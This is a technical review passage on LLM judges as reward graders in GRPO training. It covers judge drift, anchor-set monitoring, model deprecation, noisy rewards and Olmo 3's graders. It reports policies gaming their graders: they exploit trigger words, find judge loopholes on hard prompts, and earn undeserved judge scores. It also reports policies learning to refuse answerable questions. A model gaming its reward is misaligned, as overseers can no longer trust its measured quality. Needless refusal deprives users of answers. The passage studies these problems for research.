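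GRPO would also lose most of its signal. If each answer independently had a 93% chance of getting the most common score, all the scores would be equal in 56% of groups of eight, and these groups would provide no training signal. In another 34%, exactly one answer would have a different score, which would give it a large positive or negative advantage. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of groups with identical rewards as one measure of a judge's usefulness in training.

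The changes with Qwen and Gemma may do much less harm. Many of the replaced answers could be about as good as the new ones, and different judges can produce similar policies. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with three different judges were of comparable quality, though a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often. All three judges worked from detailed rubrics, which leave less room for a judge's own preferences than a general request for a score.

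Replacing a judge can change many individual labels even when the average score barely moves. *Behind Aggregate Scores* replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge of two models' answers to 500 prompts. The overall score changed by 0.18 points out of 100, but the verdict on which model won, or whether they tied, changed on 38.3% of prompts. That was about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 repeated its own grading.

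### Five version changes on student essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit of 12 judges, including five pairs of older and newer models. The main test used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times.

The table compares each pair's scores with human marks. Agreement is quadratically weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

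| Version change | Average score | Agreement with humans | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

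All five changes in the average were larger than chance would explain. The direction was unpredictable even within one family, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. All the judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so some of the changes could come from the software that runs the models.

Judges' agreement with human marks changed along with their severity in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. This refuted Sunkavalli's expectation of "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with humans stays the same. A developer who tracks agreement therefore has a good chance of noticing a large shift.

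However, that depends on the measure. A constant offset does not affect correlation, which rose slightly when Sonnet's scores fell by 133 points. A developer who tracked only correlation would have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 was a slightly better judge.

If one version grades all the rollouts in a group, GRPO cancels a uniform shift, but the shift matters when a dataset contains scores from both versions. The 133-point drop equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 scores half of a dataset and Sonnet 4.6 scores the other half. If the two halves are equally good, and the scores in each half are normally distributed with the same spread as the human marks, a developer who keeps the top 30% overall would keep about 42% of the first half and 18% of the second.

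Repeated calls do not solve this problem. Nine of the 12 judges met the audit's standard for repeatability with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. Averaging more calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate, because each judge's offset from the human marks remained. The best judge's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of English essays.

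### Anchor sets

A developer can detect a change in the judge by having it periodically regrade an anchor set, which is a fixed set of answers. Any change in their scores beyond random variation must then come from the judge, its prompt or the software that runs it. This is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes constantly. A rise in the average reward could mean that the policy has improved or that the judge has become more lenient, but only a more lenient judge would also raise the anchors' scores.

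A small set of essays can be enough to detect a large shift in a judge's scores. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that compares two versions' scores on the same 20 essays. For four of the five version changes, the monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting the shift. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, required about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' scores on a single essay had a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of at least 10.5 points, more than half the 19-point shift. Each score was an average of three calls, so a 20-essay check takes 60 new calls if the developer has kept the old version's scores.

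This monitor only detects changes in the average. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that also looks for the other two failures. Its anchors include sound and flawed proposals, and the developer asks three questions in this order:

1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half of the scores are identical, or if the averages for sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart, withhold the new version.
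2. Has the order changed by more than it does when either version repeats its own grading? If so, rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Do the versions disagree about which side of the cut-off an anchor falls on in more than 10% of cases? If so, recalibrate.

They settled on these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so they then tested the audit on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed at the cut-off on 12.5% of the anchors, which called for recalibration. On 220 other proposals, they disagreed on 32.7%, and recalibration reduced this to 19.1%. The audit was useful as a warning but greatly underestimated the disagreement.

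The trial also used only the thresholds for the first and third questions. On the anchors, the rank correlation between single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version. Under the second question, the right remedy was to rescore rather than recalibrate. The same is true of the Qwen pair, although Zhang and Yang treat the difference between those versions as mainly a shift in scale. The best straight-line conversion reduced the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores only from 1.14 to 1.06 points. Recalibration can correct an average or a cut-off, but a developer who needs to know which individual answers are better should plan to rescore them.

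The choice of anchors matters as much as their number. About 24 anchors were enough for the judges that had not lost resolution, provided the set included both good and bad examples. Random sets of eight lacked one kind or the other 62% of the time. The anchors also have to resemble the data the judge will grade. A set of Python programs would not have revealed the new Mistral judge's collapse on research proposals.

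Human labels help a developer decide which version of a judge is better, though they aren't needed to detect a change. They also allow a developer to correct a judge's offset. With 100 human-marked essays, subtracting each judge's average offset reduced the typical error in Sunkavalli's audit from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error came from disagreements about individual essays, which subtracting a constant cannot correct.

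### Checking the judge continuously

A hosted judge can change without warning, so a developer may want to keep testing it during a long training run. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every call produces too many false alarms, because each test adds another chance of one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that this procedure raised an alarm in 75% of simulations where the judge had not changed.

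Li replaces the test with imaginary bets that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the gap between the anchor scores and the human labels moves away from its original size. If the judge has not changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. There are ten bets, one on higher scores and one on lower scores for each of five grading criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitoring lasts. In the simulations it was 3%.

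The method detected a real change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved the average scores for chat answers by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. It detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one anchor call for every five ordinary answers, but in only four of 60 with 50 anchors and one call for every 20 answers. On a set of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger number of anchors and calls. One anchor call for every five answers would add 20% to the judge calls in a training run, although a run that grades thousands of rollouts per step could probably use a much smaller proportion of anchor calls.

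### When the old version disappears

Researchers can keep using an old judge only while the model remains available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Sunkavalli periodically had every judge rescore a fixed set of 12 essays as an identity check, and discovered the loss when all 12 requests failed. No other judge could replace Sonnet 4 in the comparison of versions, so the audit has no English results for it.

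Bedrock has since withdrawn the model. According to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, it reached its end of life on October 14, 2026, about 17 months after launch, and requests to it now fail. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees only 12 months of availability for models of that period. Some customers can lose access sooner. AWS's *Model lifecycle* warns that new customers can't use a model once it has "legacy" status, and that existing customers may lose access if they haven't used it for a long time.

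The withdrawal of Sonnet 4 also affected *QUBRIC*, which had used it to evaluate trained policies. Later experiments used Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, and the researchers regraded every policy in those comparisons, including the starting model. Regrading is the right remedy, but readers can't safely compare the new scores with Sonnet 4's scores in the main results.

OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. GPT-4o scored the jailbreak answers that Hu and colleagues used for safety training, and GPT-4.1 was the Arena-Hard judge that the Meta and Yale policies deceived. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six months for generally available models on the page announcing the shutdown. Using a dated version such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" protects a developer from an unannounced upgrade but not from the shutdown. Fine-tuned versions of these models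 will stop working on the same day. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using an old model, but outside researchers can't count on this.

A developer who downloads an open-weight judge can keep it indefinitely, but the judge will not improve along with the models it grades. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges fine-tuned on answers from current models have difficulty grading answers from future models, and less trouble with answers from older ones.

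### What to keep

A developer who wants others to be able to repeat the grading should keep:

- the judge's weights, or the exact dated version if the judge is hosted, and the version of the software that runs it
- the full prompt, including the rubric and the order of the answers, since a change of wording alone partly restored the new Mistral judge
- the settings, such as the temperature, the seed and the limit on the length of a verdict
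- every prompt, answer and raw verdict, with the rule that converts the judge's text into a score
- each version's scores on the anchor set.

Raw verdicts matter because converting them into votes can introduce errors. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. Their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, but it didn't save the judges' text or record which verdicts were unreadable, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from correcting these default votes. By contrast, Sunkavalli saved the full text of all 110,571 calls, which cost about $460 to make.

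A developer who has stored a judge's verdicts can retrain on the same labels, apply a different cut-off, correct a mistake in converting verdicts to labels, or train a small model to imitate the judge, all without calling the judge again.

Even with complete records, repeating a reinforcement learning run requires the original judge, because the new rollouts will differ from the recorded ones. The judge is also needed to continue the run past the last recorded step, or to test whether a different policy would have learned to exploit the same weakness. The records are enough to check how the original run turned its verdicts into rewards and advantages.

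## Training on rewards with known error rates

A judge that remains available can still give wrong verdicts. Researchers test how many wrong verdicts a training run can tolerate by deliberately corrupting some of the rewards from a reliable grader, such as a set of unit tests for code. They then know how many errors the policy trained on and can test the trained policy with the uncorrupted grader.

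### How errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of bad answers that it passes, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of good answers that it fails. On average, a good answer gets a reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a bad answer gets $\rho^+$. A good answer's average lead over a bad one is therefore

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

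Youden's index is the rate at which a grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference affects the policy. The index is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often, and negative for one that passes bad answers more often.

Gupta and Joshi report the error rates of two graders on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

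| Grader | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based check | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |

If half of the answers were good, the language model would grade 75% of all answers correctly, but the gap in average reward between good and bad answers would be only half as large as with error-free grading.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good answer's average lead in advantage is then $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the grader's rewards for that prompt. Wrong verdicts change $\sigma$ too, so how much of this lead is lost depends on how hard the prompt is. The next table applies the formula to the two graders and gives the lead as a percentage of what a perfect grader would produce.

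| Share of answers that are good | Language model | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 94% |
| 50% | 51% | 90% |
| 90% | 37% | 68% |

On hard prompts, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. If 10 of 100 answers are good, the language model passes about eight of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. On easy prompts, false negatives do more harm, and even the rule-based check loses a third of the signal.

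In the idealised model of Rad and colleagues, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as J is positive, more errors slow training in this model but don't change the final accuracy. The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code, adding errors to the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Real runs stop before the end, though. According to Gupta and Joshi, the clean run in this experiment scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The lower score with false positives fits the table above, because a policy that scores this low fails most of its problems.

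J also changes as the policy changes. The survey cites a grader without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one, so J would stay positive for the strong model only if the grader rejected fewer than 17% of its correct answers.

### Rewards flipped on purpose

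If an experimenter flips each reward with probability $p$, both error rates equal $p$ and J is $1 - 2p$. Flipping 40% of the rewards reduces J to 0.2, and flipping half of them reduces it to 0, which leaves no signal.

Policies can learn a lot from rewards that are often wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training with clean rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 75.9%. When the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, the model still reached 72.0%, gaining about 95% as much as it did with clean rewards.

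Results on this benchmark need some caution, because another team raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. But in Lv's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when the rewards for half of the questions were flipped, so its gains when 40% were flipped probably came from the remaining signal.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated their runs with different seeds, which few such studies do. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that the program passed. To add errors, they reversed all the test results for a group of rollouts with a chosen probability. They then used the correct test results to measure the share of tests passed on 90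 other problems. Each run took about 64 GPU-hours.

| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Best score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 90.0% | |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 89.6% | −0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 88.0% | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 81.7% | −8.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 59.9% | −30.1 |

Each run's best score overstates performance, but averaging two fixed late checkpoints gave similar results. On that average, the loss was below one point for every flip rate up to 20%, and two points at 30%. The 95% interval at a 20% flip rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the researchers decline to name a general limit on tolerable noise.

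Even with a 50% error rate, the policy improved on its starting score of 48.7%. The researchers had left intact the part of the reward that penalized answers without a proper code block, and the policy could still learn from that.

### Whole groups and single answers

In both experiments, a flip affected all the answers to a question at once, which is the mildest way to corrupt a reward. Plesner and colleagues also flipped smaller units, always with a probability of 10%. The next table lists the best scores.

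| What each flip reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All tests for all answers in the group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test for all answers in the group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests for one answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| One test for one answer | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors on single answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, compared with at most 1.4 for errors that covered the group. J is 0.8 in all four noisy conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs.

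GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. Flipping the rewards in 10% of groups therefore pushes the policy in the right direction 90% of the time and in exactly the opposite direction 10% of the time, which makes the average push 80% as large as it would be with clean rewards. If all the answers in a group are equally bad, their rewards are equal before and after the flip, and the group has no effect on the policy.

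Flipping the verdict on a single answer can create a signal where there should be none, as with the borderline safety verdicts. If all 16 answers in a group fail every test and each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one answer is marked as passing in 81% of such groups, which makes the updates noisier. When a judge grades each rollout in a separate call, much of its random error probably consists of flips on single answers, so the lower half of the table is the better guide to how much its errors would harm training.

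Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiment when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The model may already have been fragile, since its score in the programming experiment fell from 65.8% to 50.5% during training with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite another team's experiment, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That team had left out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

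Noisy rewards can also damage performance outside the trained task, which a developer who tests only the trained skill would miss. In one case from the survey, training Llama-3.2-3B on noisy rewards lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### False positives that the policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, while exploitable false positives can stall it or ruin the policy.

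The clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who added triggers to a rule-based check for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that training without triggers produced an accuracy of 85.6%. When the check passed every answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using it did not increase its reward enough.

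J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), measured before training, doesn't show whether the policy will learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and one bad answer in 1,000 contains it. J is then 0.999. If training teaches the policy to use the phrase in every answer, every bad answer passes and J falls to 0. Every answer now gets the same reward, so the rewards no longer discourage the policy from using the phrase.

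A trigger produces the largest advantage on hard prompts. If a share $s$ of a group passes, each passing answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$. This is +3 when 10% of the group passes and +0.33 when 90% does, so a false pass gets nine times the advantage on the harder prompt. In the GRPO runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), policies always found their loopholes on hard prompts.

That study predicted which loophole a policy would exploit first from how often the policy already produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. The predictions were correct in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, whereas predictions from the judge's false-positive rate alone were correct in only six. A developer should therefore look for the judge's weaknesses in the policy's early answers, because a list of the judge's worst mistakes may include many that this policy would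 never discover.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline when they replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted the test results. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and ended at 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, but the small one also passed more incorrect ones. The team made only one run with each judge and did not identify what the policy had exploited, if anything.

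Whether a policy finds a loophole can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 runs under one judge collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Ten runs are too few to estimate the risk of collapse precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A developer who made three runs would have a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse if the risk were 50%, and a more than even chance if it were 19%.

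Someone who repeats a successful run with a new seed may therefore get a ruined policy without having made a mistake. Repeating the run with the original seed on fully deterministic software would reproduce the success, but it wouldn't show how likely that success was.

### Wrong rejections that follow a pattern

Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a pattern in a judge's false negatives can make a policy stop answering a whole category of questions. This can happen even though false negatives seem safer than false positives, because a policy gains nothing from having a good answer rejected. In 814 training runs, policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

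The judges had no answer key and returned a probability that each answer was correct. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies trained with it never learned to abstain, so the researchers also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest, the judge passed only 35% of the untrained policy's answers and rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving it a probability of 0.96.

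Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, though none of them had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased that knowledge.

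To test the cause, the researchers copied a judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 verdicts by hand. This time they used a threshold at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The policy refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 answers passed and 90% when all 12 failed. Llama lost 38% and 42% of the capitals with two real judges at this threshold, but only 4% to 5% with equally strict random rejections.

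The loss did not show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the policies refused less on other topics. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it. At the strictest threshold, the panel still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies trained with the panel lost 85% and 95% of the former capitals.

When a grader's errors have no pattern, the policy hardly learns to exploit them on new questions. In another test, a grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a fixed formula unrelated to their content. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions. The policy had memorised individual wrong answers that the grader accepted, and had not learned a rule that applied to other questions.

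Wrong rejections spread over all topics can still do harm when refusing has a fixed reward. Uniform strictness cancels out in GRPO only if it lowers the reward for every option, including refusal. On one dataset, grading against the answer key wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. An answer that is right 75% of the time then earns about 0.47 on average, less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with a policy that output "I don't know" for every question.

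Safety training also has to teach a policy when to refuse, so a judge that often rejects right answers to chemistry questions might teach it to refuse chemistry students, though this is still a guess. Yue and Vance tried one refusal task, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the experiment could not show whether this happens. A developer can check for the problem before training by having the judge grade answers known to be right and counting the rejections for each kind of question.

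### Errors shared within a group

Averaging over a group of rollouts is supposed to dilute a single wrong verdict. This works best when the errors in a group are independent, and Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that they are not. Xin had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each and graded the answers with rule-based checks. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, eight rollouts then count as

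$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones.

One reason is that answers to the same problem tend to have the same form. If a check cannot read one square root, it will probably fail on the other seven. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units. Part of the correlation may also arise because some problems are harder to grade than others, and Xin did not separate the two causes.

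A shared error is not necessarily worse than an independent one. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the check wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. If the errors are independent, it rejects all four in only one of 10,000 groups, so the policy nearly always gets some reward for a correct answer. If the errors are fully shared, it rejects all four in one of ten groups. Every reward in those groups is zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, though it isn't pushed in a wrong direction. If the check rejects the answers because of their form, it will do so each time the problem comes up, and the policy may never learn from that problem.

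Xin's figures are for rule-based checks, not language-model judges, but a judge that misreads a prompt could make similar errors on every answer to it.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the reward $r$ by replacing it with $(r - \rho^+)/J$. Good answers then receive an average reward of 1 and bad answers an average of 0, as they would from a perfect grader. For the language model on MATH-500, a pass becomes 1.32 and a fail becomes −0.67.

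Applying this correction to the rewards has no effect in GRPO, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Gupta and Joshi point out that the published methods therefore correct the advantages instead. Dividing by J also magnifies random variation, because it doubles the gap between a pass and a fail when J is 0.5 and makes it ten times as large when J is 0.1.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a set of labelled answers to estimate how often the grader reverses a reward, then corrects the training signal. With real reward models, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. For a judge like the one on MATH-500, a set of 100 good and 100 bad answers would put J between about 0.38 and 0.62, so the right correction factor could be from 1.6 to 2.6.

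Another method in the survey needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second grader. With errors the researchers added, it scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without the correction. It gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points when the errors came from real graders.

These corrections assume that all good answers are equally likely to be rejected and all bad answers are equally likely to pass. Zhu and Kang broke this assumption by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. The second method then failed even when given the true error rates. No one has tested either method against false positives that a model could learn to exploit.

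The experiment with the 12 capitals shows that an average error rate can hide errors that affect what the policy learns. The questions about those capitals made up 1.6% of the training set, so changing their verdicts barely altered the grader's error rates, but the change determined whether the policy gave up the category. A correction based on the averages would have been almost the same for both versions of the grader.

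### Safety data and the judge's own randomness

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can check the answers, and much less comes from alignment data. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two policies on safety data, with a judge's verdicts as the reward. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that an answer is harmful. They trained the policies under several versions of the reward, with two seeds for each. The next table shows what share of the harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test succeeded.

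| Policy and reward | Before training | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judge's probability | 28.7% | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama, pass or fail | 28.7% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen, judge's probability | 24.0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, second judge for uncertain verdicts | 24.0% | 6.0% | 23.7% |

In the last row, one seed produced a much safer policy and the other left it almost unchanged.

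Jev's errors were also one-sided. Among answers that people had labelled, it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. When the team rounded Jev's probabilities to a pass or a fail, the Llama policy gave more harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. According to a separate safety model, their share of the policy's answers to harmful prompts rose by about 1.5 points in both runs. On HarmBench alone, training would have seemed only to make the policy safer. The safety model probably overstates the problem, because when people audited passed answers that it had flagged in other runs, they judged only 13% to be harmful.

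A new seed changes the whole run, including the policy's rollouts, so differences between seeds don't isolate the effect of the judge's randomness. No published experiment on safety or instruction data appears to vary only the judge's randomness across several seeds. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* comes close, since it trains policies on open-ended tasks with different ways of prompting the judge, but changing the prompting method changes the judge's systematic errors as well as its random ones.

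Without such an experiment, a developer can at least compare the judge's noise with the differences it has to detect. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often GRPO gives an answer an advantage with the correct sign. For an answer one standard deviation from the group's mean, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{SNR}}{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

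where $G$ is the size of the group and SNR is the variance of the answers' true quality divided by the variance of the judge's error. With eight rollouts, the sign is right 98% of the time if the SNR is 4, 86% if it is 1 and 70% if it is 0.25. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

Repeated scores measure only part of that error. Zheng and colleagues had three judges, run at temperature zero, score group travel plans. Gemini 3 Flash always gave an unchanged plan the same score, but its scores sometimes varied by more than a point when the researchers reworded or rearranged a plan without changing its content. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a commercial model, describes a similar check on judges before reinforcement learning. It compares how much scores vary between answers with how much they vary when the judge rescores the same answer.

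Measuring the effect on the trained policy takes more training runs than most teams do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that confirming a five-point gain takes about 16 runs with each of the two settings, and confirming a two-point gain takes about 99. At the usual statistical standards, these figures imply a standard deviation of about five points between runs. If the standard deviation were one point, four runs per setting would be enough for a two-point gain.

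A direct test of the judge's randomness would use deterministic software, give every run the same prompts and policy seed, and change only the judge's seed. Any difference between the trained policies would then come from the judge's seed. Such a test could take little compute. Each of Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours on one small GPU, so 20 runs of that size would take about 60 GPU-hours.

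## Olmo 3: fixed checks for some data, a judge for the rest

A developer can limit a judge's costs and errors by using it only for answers that a program can't grade. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this with Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process, and Ai2 released the data, code and weights.

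The two main versions of Olmo 3 are Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both are trained first on example answers, then on preference pairs with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning, where each kind of prompt has its own grader.

| Prompts | Think | Instruct | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 38,000 | Functions that test each requirement |
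| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 | Comparison with an answer key |
| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | Test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | Judge |

Programs therefore grade 80% of the prompts for Think and 71% of those for Instruct.

The mathematics check cleans up the final answer and compares it with the key using SymPy, an algebra library that can match different ways of writing the same number. The code check runs the program on a set of test cases. GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases for slightly more than half of Think's coding prompts. The team ran these tests on a solution GPT-4.1 had also written, deleted the tests that failed, and kept the problem if more than 80% had passed. If GPT-4.1 misread a problem the same way when writing the tests and the solution, the check will grade programs against that misreading on every run.

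### One instruction and its check

The precise-instruction prompts contain up to five requirements that a program can test, some of them from a benchmark called IFEval. Suppose a user asks for a film review of at least 200 words without any commas. One function counts the words and another searches for a comma. The reward is 1 if the review passes both tests and 0 otherwise. The tests don't measure the quality of the review, so 200 words of nonsense without commas would get 1.

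This all-or-nothing rule makes long lists of requirements hard to learn from. If a policy meets each of five requirements half the time, independently, only 3% of its answers meet all five, and 78% of groups of eight answers contain no pass. Ettinger and colleagues discard groups in which every reward is the same and draw new ones until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but it also makes grading mistakes more common in the batch, because a group of eight failed answers is discarded unless the check wrongly passes one.

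Training with the checks also helped the model follow requirements that were not in its training data. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Think model's score rose from 28.3% to 41.6% on IFBench, which tests such requirements, and from 75.9% to 88.2% on IFEval.

When the team trained only on instruction prompts, however, IFEval scores rose but scores fell on AlpacaEval, the benchmark of general chat. Training on all four kinds of prompt kept both scores high, and the team credits the judge with keeping the chat answers well formed. The evidence is indirect, because the mixture also added mathematics and code. The AlpacaEval grades also come from GPT-4.1, which had given the Meta and Yale policies undeservedly high scores on a similar benchmark. Even with a judge in the mixture, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 69.7% to 59.8% on AlpacaEval during reinforcement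 learning.

### The chat judge

The judge is Qwen3 32B with its thinking mode turned off. The team ran it on its own hardware with vLLM and allowed up to 32,768 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. They prompted it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and compliance with the user's instructions, and to give priority to the system prompt if there is one. The judge still reasons briefly, because it writes a short explanation before giving a single score from 1 to 10.

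For some prompts the judge also gets a reference answer, though it is allowed to give full marks to any other valid answer. Experts wrote the references for a set of college-level questions, and GPT-4.1 extracted others from older training data. The remaining third of Think's chat prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and apparently have no reference, so the score depends entirely on the judge's own assessment.

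The reward runs from 0 to 1, so the training code has to convert the judge's score. The conversion matters because Olmo 3, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation when computing advantages. Suppose the code divides the score by 10. If eight chat answers are equally good and the judge gives one of them one point too many, that answer's advantage is 0.0875. If eight mathematics answers are wrong and the check passes one of them, its advantage is 0.875. Ordinary GRPO would give 2.65 in both cases. Olmo 3's version makes the judge's small errors nearly harmless, but a false pass from a fixed check still has a large effect.

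Fixed checks also reduce the amount of judging. The 7-billion-parameter Think run had 1,400 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, or about 717,000 rollouts in total. If about a fifth of them were chat answers, the judge gave roughly 146,000 verdicts, compared with at least 1.2 million in the Meta and Yale run.

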